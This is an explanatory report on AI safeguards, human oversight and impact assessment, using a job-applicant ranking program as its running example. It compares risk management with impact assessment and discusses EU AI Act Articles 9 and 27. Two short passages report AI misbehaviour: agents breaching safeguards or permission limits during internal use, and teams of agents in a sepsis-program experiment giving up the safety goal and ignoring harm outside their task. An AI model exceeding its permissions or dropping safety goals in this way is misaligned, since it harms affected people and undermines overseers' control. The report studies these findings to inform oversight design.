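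OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is one in 2,000, as in the second row of the table above. OpenAI acknowledges that a system sensitive enough to be useful will flag some people who are not at risk. These mistakes matter less if the response is mild. Someone who didn't need a hotline number can ignore it, whereas a biology student whose question goes to a weaker model gets a worse answer.

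For conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reported three results:

- In real use, the rate of responses that fell short of its standards dropped by an estimated 65%.
- On difficult conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers than from an older model, GPT-4o.
- On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 91% of answers met the standards, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

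All three results point the same way, so ChatGPT's answers probably did improve. But OpenAI both wrote the standards and measured performance against them. It also made several changes around the same time, so the drop in undesirable answers in real use can't be attributed to any one of them. The experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. Most importantly, the results cover ChatGPT's answers, not what happened to the people who received them.

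A later update to ChatGPT addressed warning signs spread over several conversations. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in difficult tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes.

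The notes create a privacy risk because they record some of the most sensitive things a person can tell a chatbot. They are also sometimes wrong, scoring an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, which reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate either.

### Permissions, and people who approve everything

Limits on permissions can prevent harm even when nobody recognises it. If the ranking program has no access to email, it can't send a wrong rejection, whatever the reason for its mistake. But limits are inconvenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability. Limits can also fail. During internal use of its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found breaches of its safeguards or permission limits in fewer than 0.01% of the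 outputs it monitored, which is very rare but could still mean almost 100 per million.

Many developers compromise by letting an agent act only after a person approves. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them.

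Hyrax reports better evidence from a test in which Anthropic showed 1,053 people a dangerous command each. Only 13.6% blocked it, while the automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product and ran the test, and the drop may partly reflect differences between people who work through long sessions and those who don't. Even so, human review is a poor safeguard if it misses about six in seven dangerous commands.

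Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. They may read one plan more carefully than 50 commands, though a plan may also give them more to disagree with. If closer reading explains the rejections, the employer should ask a recruiter to approve the criteria for a vacancy and the final shortlist, rather than confirm each of 200 rejected applications.

The filter scored better than the people in the test, but they were clicking through requests while trying to get other work done, not reviewing them carefully. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic itself warns that the filter can't simply replace careful human review where a mistake would be very costly.

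### What helps people catch a machine's mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice and overlooking problems the machine did not flag. For example, a recruiter might interview a weak candidate because the program ranked him first, or never open the application of a strong candidate it ranked 180th. The second error matters more to the rejected applicant and is harder to notice.

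Estimates of how often people follow wrong advice vary with the task and the people. In an experiment on medical images, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases, although the AI improved participants' performance overall. Time pressure seemed to make the bias more severe. It didn't measurably change how often the bias occurred, but there were so few cases that the experiment could have missed an effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a group from the US Military Academy with the general public and found rates of 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other.

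Human review can fail even when people reject some wrong answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who asked people to assess criminal defendants before trial, with or without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions. Similarly, the doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study corrected very little of the bias in the health-care score.

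*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on a machine's answer if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations help only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Otherwise, they can make people trust the machine more. An explanation such as "ranked low because of limited recent experience" may therefore persuade a recruiter without giving her anything to check. A link to the part of the CV that the program used would be more useful.

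Warning recruiters about AI errors takes less effort, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a study from the same year which found that such warnings reduce the bias people pick up from the AI. But a warning doesn't reduce the recruiter's workload. Under the earlier requirement, recruiters read 20 random low-ranked applications per vacancy and decide on each before seeing its score. At six minutes each, this takes two hours, which the employer has to allow for in the deadline.

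The employer can also measure whether review works, for example by adding 50 applications that experienced recruiters have already judged strong to the low-ranked ones that staff read over a year. Review is a real safeguard if staff pick out 45 of them, but if they pick out seven, in line with the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, the employer can't count on it to correct the ranking.

### Giving one person responsibility and authority

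A team of competent AI agents can still have no member that checks the whole system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching that many cases would cost $1,445 per patient even with no unnecessary treatments. The test therefore showed which goal the agents gave up.

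Teams of agents gave up safety more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and they were less likely to fix harm they noticed because it often lay outside their assigned task.

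Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points compared with an ordinary team. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety requirements document. This combination was more reliable than the lead alone, which helped less consistently with two of the five models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were responsible for safety.

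The team also built news recommenders meant to avoid misinformation without losing readers. The gaps there were smaller (3 to 17 points), and the combination brought all but one model within a few points of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their safer sepsis programs necessarily cost more. The experiment doesn't show how human teams behave, but it supports giving the safety lead real authority. For the ranking program, a safety lead who couldn't delay a launch or extend a recruiter's deadline could only report the problem.

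### Complaints and repair

A complaint procedure can correct a mistake that every other safeguard missed, but only if the person affected knows that something went wrong. Fable 5 notifies users when it switches to the weaker model, so they can object immediately. A rejected job applicant usually learns only that she didn't get the job. The employer could add two sentences to the rejection email, one saying that a program ranked her application and one explaining how to request a second reading.

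Even then, most people won't complain. Under Design B from the earlier comparison, the employer wrongly rejects 480 people a year. If one in 20 of them asks for a second reading, and the employer corrects every mistake it finds, 24 people benefit and the other 456 remain wrongly rejected. So when a complaint reveals a general fault, such as misreading career breaks, the employer should search its records for everyone else affected and contact them too.

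The employer also has to correct a mistaken rejection before someone else starts the job. After that, it can only offer the applicant an interview for the next suitable vacancy, which helps them less. Holding a job open for a week after sending rejections would therefore make the complaint procedure more useful, but it would slow hiring.

### From monitoring back to design

OpenAI describes its work on distress as a loop in which it defines the problem, measures it, checks the approach with outside experts, reduces the risk, and then measures again. Anthropic went through a similar cycle when it narrowed its biology filter after launch. Both companies used what they learned after release to change the safeguard or the model.

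Users notice false alarms and complain, so developers can learn from them more easily than from misses, which are much harder to find. In the earlier example with one harmful action in 10,000, the filter lets through about 996,000 actions, of which 17 are harmful. A reviewer reading those actions at random would have to read nearly 59,000 on average to find a harmful one. Developers of systems with rare harms therefore also rely on difficult test cases, although OpenAI cautions that error rates on its tests do not represent ordinary use. It also warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and methods will change.

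Random checks work much better for the ranking program because its mistakes are more common. If recruiters normally read 6,000 of the 20,000 applications, the other 14,000 include the 480 qualified people whom Design B wrongly rejects. A random sample of 2,000 of those unread applications would include about 69 of these people. If 30 of the 69 trained abroad, when only 10% of all applicants did, the provider would know which group to investigate, even if nobody had complained.

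As a temporary safeguard, recruiters could read every application from someone who trained abroad. That is 2,000 applications a year, or 200 hours at six minutes each. Meanwhile, the provider could collect more records from these applicants, correct how the program reads their qualifications, and test the new version on applications it has not seen. The employer should end the extra reading only when a new random sample shows that the program no longer misses foreign-trained applicants more often than others.

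## How does an impact assessment differ from risk management in software engineering?

An impact assessment examines a product's effects on society, whereas risk management in software engineering is meant to stop projects from failing. A company that counts only its own losses can correctly calculate that a harm to 400 people isn't worth fixing. The two processes overlap a good deal, and software companies were managing risk long before governments asked for impact assessments, so a company that already manages risk may assume that an impact assessment is the same work.

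### Boehm's formula and the satellite experiment

Boehm (1991), in *Software Risk Management*, described what successful software managers had in common at TRW, an American aerospace company, and elsewhere. They dealt first with problems that combined a large possible loss with a high probability, though they generally didn't use the vocabulary of risk management. Boehm wrote their rule as a formula for risk exposure (RE):

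RE = P(UO) × L(UO)

UO stands for an unsatisfactory outcome, P(UO) is its probability, and L(UO) is the loss to the parties affected if it happens.

His main example is a $20 million satellite experiment. The scientists writing their own control software understand the experiment well but are inexperienced with software and somewhat casual about it. The satellite's manager gets an estimate of a 0.4 chance of an error that would destroy the experiment, so the exposure is 0.4 × $20 million, or $8 million. The manager can help the scientists adopt better methods, at no extra cost, or pay a contractor $500,000 to check the software independently.

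| Option | Chance of a critical error | Expected loss | Cost of the option | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.4 | $8.0 million | None | $8.0 million |
| Better methods | 0.1 | $2.0 million | None | $2.0 million |
| Independent checking | 0.04 | $0.8 million | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |

Independent checking is the best choice on these figures. The manager can also work out how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the answer. Better methods would be the best choice if the contractor charged more than $1.2 million, or if the scientists could reduce their own chance of a critical error to below 0.065.

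For rougher estimates, Boehm suggests rating probability and loss from 0 to 10 and multiplying them. This method has the weaknesses of other made-up scales. In his example, an error that destroys the experiment scores 30 to 50. The risk that features meant to keep the software running after a fault will make it perform unacceptably scores 28 to 56, a range so wide that the manager can't tell which risk is worse. Boehm's sample plan therefore budgets $70,000 for a prototype to find out. It names three people and lists what they must deliver by the third, seventh and tenth weeks.

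This method is practical, and managers liked it, but it is limited because Boehm's "parties affected" are customers, developers, users and maintainers. Customers and developers suffer when a project is late or over budget, users when the software is unreliable or does the wrong thing, and maintainers when its quality is poor. Boehm also lists the ten main sources of risk in software projects, based on a survey of experienced managers. They include staff shortages, unrealistic schedules and constantly changing requirements, but not harm to people outside the project.

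It hardly matters for a satellite experiment if the list includes only developers, customers, users and maintainers. For the program that ranks job applicants, those are the provider, the employer, the recruiters and the provider's engineers, so the list leaves out all 20,000 applicants.

### How the standards define risk and impact

The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation, defines risk more broadly than Boehm's formula, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives needn't be financial.

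In risk management, the objectives are normally the organisation's. Suppose an employer wants to fill 100 jobs by spring. A program that wrongly rejects 400 qualified people may not threaten that objective if enough good applicants remain at the top of the list. The harm to those 400 people would count as a risk if the employer had also made fair treatment of applicants an objective, which the definition of risk allows but doesn't require.

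ISO/IEC 42005, the impact assessment standard published in May 2025, starts with the people affected. Its final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines an impact assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI considers the impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The definition does not mention uncertainty or the organisation's objectives.

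| | Risk management in a software project | AI impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Whose loss counts | The company's and its project partners' | Individuals', groups' and society's, including people who never use the system |
| Effects that are certain | Usually treated as costs or savings in the budget | Included |
| Benefits | Left out of Boehm's formula; ISO 31000 includes them if they affect the organisation's objectives | Included if they affect people or society |
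| Who can accept the result | The project manager or a more senior one | Usually a manager too, though some public schemes require outside review or approval |
| Who sees it | Managers, and sometimes the customer | Stakeholders "where appropriate", and sometimes a regulator or the public |
| What it produces | A ranked list of risks, and plans with names, dates and budgets | A record of who is affected, how, and what the organisation will do about it |

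Impact assessment and risk management are most alike in who can accept the result. ISO/IEC list the organisation's "risk appetite", or how much risk it is willing to take, among the factors that can shape an impact assessment. A company can therefore follow the guidance carefully and still decide by itself that a harm to other people is acceptable. The guidance also uses the phrase "where appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of freedom over who can read the documents.

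The two practices differ in whose losses count because they have different origins. Boehm was trying to prevent runaway projects, and he cites a survey that found them at 35% of 600 firms. Assessments of AI's effects on rights come partly from the business and human rights movement. ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments* traces them to the UN Guiding Principles and similar standards, which expect organisations to identify and reduce the harm that their products and operations do to people's rights, even if that harm never costs the organisation anything.

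### Design A on both forms

Suppose the employer uses Design A from the earlier comparison, which wrongly rejects 400 qualified people a year, 300 of them over 50. The provider could improve the program, but the employer would have to pay $60,000. The new version would wrongly reject 204 fewer people over 50 each year, leaving 96, and the number of younger people wrongly rejected would stay the same.

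The employer's risk manager identifies a discrimination claim as an unsatisfactory outcome. A claim would cost $400,000, and the manager estimates a 5% chance of one this year, so the exposure is 0.05 × $400,000, or $20,000. The manager rejects the improvement because it would cost $60,000 and reduce the exposure by at most $20,000.

The same program looks different in an impact assessment:

| What happens | In the risk calculation | In the impact assessment |
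|---|---|---|
| The program wrongly rejects 400 qualified people | A 5% chance of a $400,000 claim | 400 people lose a fair chance at a job, 300 of them over 50 |
| The program processes 20,000 people's data | Nothing, unless the data might leak | An intrusion on 20,000 people, which has to be justified |
| The employer keeps nine of its 15 recruiters | A saving on wages | Six people lose their jobs |
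| Recruiters working alone used to wrongly reject 900 people | Nothing | 500 fewer wrongful rejections than before |

The last row lists a benefit of the program. An honest impact assessment includes benefits too, because without them a reader couldn't tell whether abandoning Design A would help or hurt applicants. The reader would also need to know how many of the 900 were over 50.

The manager's arithmetic was correct, but a longer period would have changed the answer. If the employer kept the program for four years with the same 5% chance each year, the exposure would be $80,000, and the improvement would pay for itself. It would also pay for itself if the chance in a single year were above 15%.

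A bigger problem is that the exposure depends on whether applicants find out that a program ranked them. Suppose the employer starts telling rejected applicants this, and the chance of a claim rises to 20%. The exposure rises from $20,000 to $80,000, although the program treats everybody as before. The employer could now pay $60,000 for the improvement, or it could stop telling applicants and return to an exposure of $20,000, which is $40,000 cheaper. By this calculation, the best mitigation is not to tell applicants about the program.

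Insurance has a similar result. Boehm lists risk transfer as one way to deal with a risk, and an insurance policy is a common example. For perhaps $25,000 a year, the employer could pass most of the cost of a claim to an insurer, but Design A would still reject the same 400 people.

Multiplying probability by loss doesn't cause either problem. Putting a price on a lost job is uncomfortable, but leaving the applicants out of the calculation values their losses at zero. If the manager instead valued each wrongful rejection at $5,000, the improvement would prevent $1.02 million of losses a year for $60,000. It would be worth its price in the first year at any value above $294 per person.

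One weakness of the impact assessment is that it doesn't require anyone to act on its findings, whereas Boehm's method ends in a decision and a budget. A manager could write down "400 people", file the document and keep Design A.

### Where the contrast blurs

Some risk management does consider outsiders. Safety engineers, for example, have always counted injuries to people who don't operate a machine. One of their standard cases is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, partly because of software errors. The patients were affected non-users, and any safety engineer would have counted them even though the hospital was the customer. STPA and the ISO/IEC guide on product safety belong to this tradition.

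Newer AI standards also cover effects on the public. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, requires the organisation to consider consequences for individuals and societies, as well as for itself, when it assesses risks. It also requires a separate impact assessment, whose results the organisation must consider in its risk assessment. According to the introduction to the 2025 ISO/IEC standard, two related standards, one on AI governance and one on AI risk management, also call for attention to people and society.

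The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2023, goes further towards merging the two. It covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, and one of its tasks is to work out a system's impacts on individuals, groups and society. A company that followed the framework properly would find the 300 older applicants without doing anything it called an impact assessment.

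The column that describes losses is a better guide to what a document covers than its title. If every entry in that column is a lawsuit, a delay or bad publicity, the company has assessed risks to itself, even if the title includes the word "impact".

However, merging the two can hide harm to people outside the company. On a shared five-point scale, a manager might rate both a $400,000 claim and the loss of 300 people's chance of a job as a 4. The company can then reduce its total score by insuring against the claim, which does nothing for the 300 people. Recording losses to the company and losses to other people in separate columns, with separate totals, avoids this at almost no expense. The form also needs a place for effects that are certain, because asking for the likelihood of each event encourages staff to leave out the ones that happen every day.

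### Change impact analysis

Software engineers use "impact" in another sense. Bohner and Arnold, who edited a 1996 book on change impact analysis, defined it as identifying the potential consequences of a change to a program, or estimating what has to be modified to make the change.

Suppose an engineer wants to remove graduation years from the ranking program. She traces every part of the code that uses them and finds the application form, two database tables, the scoring model, 14 automated tests and a monthly report for employers. From this list, the team can see how much work the change involves and what it might break.

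An impact analysis in software engineering lists the parts of the system that a change affects, such as database tables. It doesn't cover what happens to applicants, some of whom gain from the change while others lose. A provider that promises an "impact analysis" of every update may mean only that its engineers check whether the software still runs.

The two kinds of analysis are useful together. ISO/IEC advise organisations to consider a new impact assessment when a system's data, performance, or intended use or users change, or when the law that applies to it changes. The organisation should do the assessment before it makes the change. An engineer tracing the effects of an update can see that it alters the model's data, so her analysis can prompt the new assessment.

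### How one process feeds the other

An impact assessment gives risk managers information they wouldn't otherwise have. In the process ISO/IEC describe, an organisation learns of foreseeable effects on people and society, then includes them in its overall risk assessment. If the employer didn't know that Design A wrongly rejects 300 older applicants a year, it had little basis for estimating the chance of a claim at 5%.

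Risk management has the advantage of giving a finding an owner, a deadline and a budget, as in Boehm's plan for the prototype. For the ranking program, the entry might be: "By 1 March, the product manager will release a version that wrongly rejects no more than 100 applicants aged over 50 per year, on a budget of $60,000." Somebody can check in March whether the manager did this.

Information can disappear on the way from one document to the other, though.

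| Finding in the impact assessment | How a manager might enter it as a company risk | Who or what drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people over 50 wrongly rejected | A discrimination claim | Applicants who never find out |
| Personal data of 20,000 people processed | A data breach | The intrusion when nothing leaks |
| Six recruiters lose their jobs | A strike that delays hiring | The jobs, if nobody strikes |
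| Ten employers reject the same person | None, because no single employer is responsible | The whole harm |

The entries in the middle column are reasonable, since a company should prepare for claims and breaches, but they become misleading when they replace the findings on the left. If the employer insures itself against a claim, it has dealt with the first risk and can close it, but the finding that produced the risk is still true. The employer should list both and close the finding only when fewer qualified people lose out.

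### Article 9 and Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides the work between the provider of a high-risk system and some of its deployers. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system. This differs from risk management in Boehm's sense because the provider must look for risks to people's "health, safety or fundamental rights", whether or not they threaten its business.

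Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance (*Article 27*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

| | Article 9 | Article 27 |
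|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The provider | Certain deployers |
| When | Throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
| What it covers | Risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; who it will affect; possible harms; human oversight; complaints |
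| Condition for going ahead | The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable | No limit on the harm |
| Who gets the result | Authorities can examine the provider's technical documentation | The deployer sends a completed form to the authority that supervises the market |

Neither article matches the definitions above exactly. Article 9 is called risk management but concerns harm to outsiders. Article 27 is called an impact assessment, but it covers risks of harm and not benefits.

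Some causes of harm can also fall outside both processes. The hiring manager's two-day deadline was one of the main causes of harm in the STPA of the ranking program. According to the European Commission, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. The provider must consider the context in which customers will presumably use the program, but only the employer can change the deadline. A city council that used the program would have to describe its hiring process under Article 27, and that description might include the deadline. A private supermarket chain with the same deadline appears to have no duty under Article 27, although data protection law may require it to assess the effects on applicants' privacy and other rights.

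*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis, attributes part of the difference to purpose. It argues that providers have the same duties throughout the EU because those duties are meant mainly to let AI products circulate freely. It treats Article 27 as only a minimum and says national authorities may examine public bodies' systems more strictly. If that is right, a government could require its hospitals to do a fuller assessment before using the ranking program, but it couldn't add to the provider's duties under Article 9.

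Deployers will soon have an official form for Article 27. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, discusses the draft. The EU's AI Office wrote the draft with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), and deployers will have to use the form once it is final. Such guidance seems necessary, since FRA found in interviews with providers, deployers and experts that many didn't know how to assess risks to rights systematically.

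A note for EU-funded researchers, which isn't official EU guidance, describes one possible method. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a procedure that Mantelero describes as consistent with the AI Act. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers rate likelihood and severity separately for each right, using four levels, without giving numerical scores or averaging across rights.

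Rating each right separately is nearly the opposite of calculating a single exposure figure. If a team did use numbers, it might give Design A a 4 for discrimination, 2 each for the right to work and privacy, and 1 each for free expression and free association. The average would be 2, which sounds mild. Without an average, the 4 remains visible and somebody has to respond to it. The drawback is that the five ratings alone aren't enough for a manager to decide where to spend a single budget.

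### When the two articles apply

Both duties were due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready.

| Type of system | Article 9 applies from | Article 27 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027, for the deployers it covers |
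| AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Not applicable |

The regulation did not change the wording of Article 9, but it allows the Commission to limit how that article and others apply to AI in certain regulated products if the law on those products already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The regulation also moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the rules for machines. Neither change affects the ranking program.

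The changes to Article 27 are small but practical. Many deployers already have to assess the effects of their data processing under data protection law. The old text required them to complement that assessment with the Article 27 one. They may now copy the relevant parts of the data protection assessment into the Article 27 assessment or refer to them there. This avoids duplicate work, but a deployer might paste in several pages about privacy and write very little about discrimination.

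A rule on older systems may matter more than the new dates. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, the Act's requirements apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that new copies of the same model are also exempt if the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

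A provider that starts selling Design A in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting Article 9. If in 2028 it replaced "resembles past hires" with a better definition of a good applicant, that could count as a significant change, and the provider would then have to meet all the duties. The rule spares companies from rebuilding products they have already sold, but it could make keeping a harmful design cheaper than correcting it. Laws against discrimination apply to the employer either way.

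Critics disagree about whether the Act asks too much or too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that it overregulates high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. They can both be partly right, since a duty can burden the companies it covers and still miss most of the people who need protection. There are no results yet because the duties have not begun.

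### Do assessments construct the impacts they measure?

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) questions whether an assessment can simply record a system's impacts. It distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors define so that they can measure them and hold somebody responsible for them. An impact stands in for a harm and may represent it poorly. Which harms become impacts depends on who does the assessment, what methods they have and who will judge the result.

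To count the 400 wrongful rejections under Design A, for example, somebody has to decide who was qualified. The provider paid experienced recruiters to do this, and a stricter panel might have found only 250. The assessment also has no number for some real harms. Neither panel would count a 56-year-old who gave up when she saw that the form required a graduation year, because she never applied. Nor would they count the worry of somebody who applies 60 times and hears nothing.

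Moss and colleagues developed the argument in *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report for the research institute Data & Society, by comparing impact assessments in fields such as environmental protection, privacy and human rights. They identified ten components that every impact assessment scheme has to define, including who the assessors are, whether the public can see the results and take part, and how people can get redress. A company that defines all ten by itself can produce an assessment that looks thorough but finds only the impacts the company is prepared to deal with.

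All measurement involves choices of this kind, and risk management involves them at least as much as impact assessment does. The $20,000 exposure depended on a guess about who would sue, a one-year period and a decision to leave out the applicants' own losses. The need for such choices is therefore no reason to prefer a financial calculation to an impact assessment.

Some measures are still better than others. The health-care score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied looked fair when judged by cost and biased when judged by patients' health. The choice of measure had hidden a serious harm, which supports Metcalf and colleagues. But the case also shows that outsiders with data can demonstrate that one measure is worse than another, and this is much easier when assessors publish their definitions and data.

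Metcalf and colleagues want to keep impact assessments but have the people who experience the harms help define what counts as an impact. For the ranking program, older job seekers might ask the provider to count people who start the form and don't finish it. This number is easy to collect, but the provider's engineers might not think of it. The provider still decides what to measure, though, if it can ignore what job seekers say.

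Another remedy is to give the company less choice. ENNHRI (2025), which represents Europe's national human rights institutions, wants the methods and benchmarks for Article 27 to be based on human rights standards, and wants assessments to cover harms to groups and to society. Those standards are also human-made, but legislatures and courts made them in public, and a provider can't rewrite them before a product launch. However, they are too general to settle how large a gap in error rates is acceptable.

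The official form for Article 27 will settle some of these choices for every deployer it covers. If the form has no question about people who give up before applying, few deployers will look for them, and the authorities that read the forms won't learn about them. The European Commission is accepting comments on the draft form until 15 January 2027.

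## Do assessments change what gets built?

The share of teams that complete impact assessments doesn't measure how often the results change a design or stop a project, or whether fewer people are harmed as a result. Suppose 80 of every 100 teams complete an assessment, a quarter of those 80 change their design because of it, and half of those changes reduce harm. The company could truthfully report that 80% of its teams had done an assessment, but only ten of the 100 products would be less harmful.

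Researchers have learned something about how teams treat assessments, less about whether assessments alter designs, and almost nothing about whether they reduce harm.

### How teams treat the forms

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes responsible AI (RAI) practice at a technology organisation that had done most of what the guidance recommends. It had a governance team, assessment templates, training and personal coaching. The researchers spent about 22 hours in its meetings and working sessions in 2023. In project meetings, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Developers mostly ignored the templates, and one said she would use them only if she had to. One team filled them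 in after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers could take notes but not record, so it can't establish how common such behaviour is. But it shows that good templates and willing helpers aren't always enough.

Counts of assessments are hard to interpret, even in Canada, where the federal government publishes completed ones. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments cover the immigration department's systems. That department may automate more decisions than others, or other departments may be skipping assessments they should do. To find out, someone would need to know how many systems required an assessment.

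The government's public register of AI systems doesn't give that number. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. Departments use 86% of the systems internally, and many of these, such as document summarisers, may not influence decisions about anyone.

Companies do not consistently publish the findings of their AI assessments, or even disclose that an assessment took place, according to *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization.

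### Why organisations abandon AI systems

An assessment would have its clearest effect if it stopped a harmful project. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) investigated why organisations decide not to build an AI system, or stop building or using one. They listed possible reasons from about 160 academic papers, news articles and industry reports, and grouped these reasons into six categories. They then collected real cases from a public database and a survey.

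The AIAAIC database records incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms, and had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched organisations' recorded responses for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped". They found 143 entries and removed 52 that didn't involve an abandoned AI system. Of the remaining 91 systems, organisations dropped 77 (85%) after deployment, about 5% at the proposal stage and about 5% during pilots.

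The researchers surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems, and 28 gave usable answers. These respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that had gone ahead although the respondent thought they should have been stopped. Each case could have several reasons.

| Reason | Public database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or loss of privacy | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
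| Feedback or resistance from stakeholders | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Too little money, time, expertise or computing power | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

The paper's text gives slightly different totals for four of the database categories (for example, 26 cases with development problems rather than 23), but the same figure for ethical concerns.

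The two sources collect different kinds of case, so comparing them doesn't show that the public makes organisations stop for ethical reasons while developers stop for practical ones. A system usually has to be in use and upset somebody before it gets into a database of controversies. A project that ended because the team couldn't get enough data upsets nobody, and journalists rarely hear of it. Journalists also see criticism of a system more easily than its budget.

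Suppose companies abandon 1,000 projects, 100 of them for ethical reasons. If the database records half of those 100 but only six of the other 900, ethical concerns will account for 50 of its 56 entries, or 89%, even though they ended only 10% of the abandoned projects. These figures are invented, but they show that the 89% in the table could result almost entirely from which cases get recorded.

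The survey has the opposite problem, because several of its cases were tools for software engineers, such as one that summarised their notifications, where serious ethical concerns are less likely. The respondents were volunteers from professional networks, and 17 cases are too few for reliable percentages. Five of the 17 systems went ahead, and including them blurs the comparison. Among the 12 that organisations abandoned, ethical concerns were a factor in three and development problems in 11.

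None of the respondents who wanted to stop one of those five systems gave an ethical reason. One had warned that a program for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first" and overruled this technical objection.

Neither source can show how often an assessment stops a project. Discouragingly, though, 77 of the 91 systems in the database were already in use when their organisations dropped them. Most of the survey respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to build a system, so an assessment that includes that decision might fill a gap.

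The survey also suggests that an assessment could be more persuasive if it pointed to cost or missing data, since managers may stop a project for those reasons when an ethical objection alone wouldn't persuade them. For the program that ranks job applicants, "we have no reliable measure of a good applicant, and getting one would cost $15,000" might work better than "the ranking may be unfair to older people", although both describe the same fault. One team in the survey stopped while still defining its task, after struggling to find reliable data on which fishing vessels had broken the rules. Two others had similar trouble but carried on until they had trained a model.

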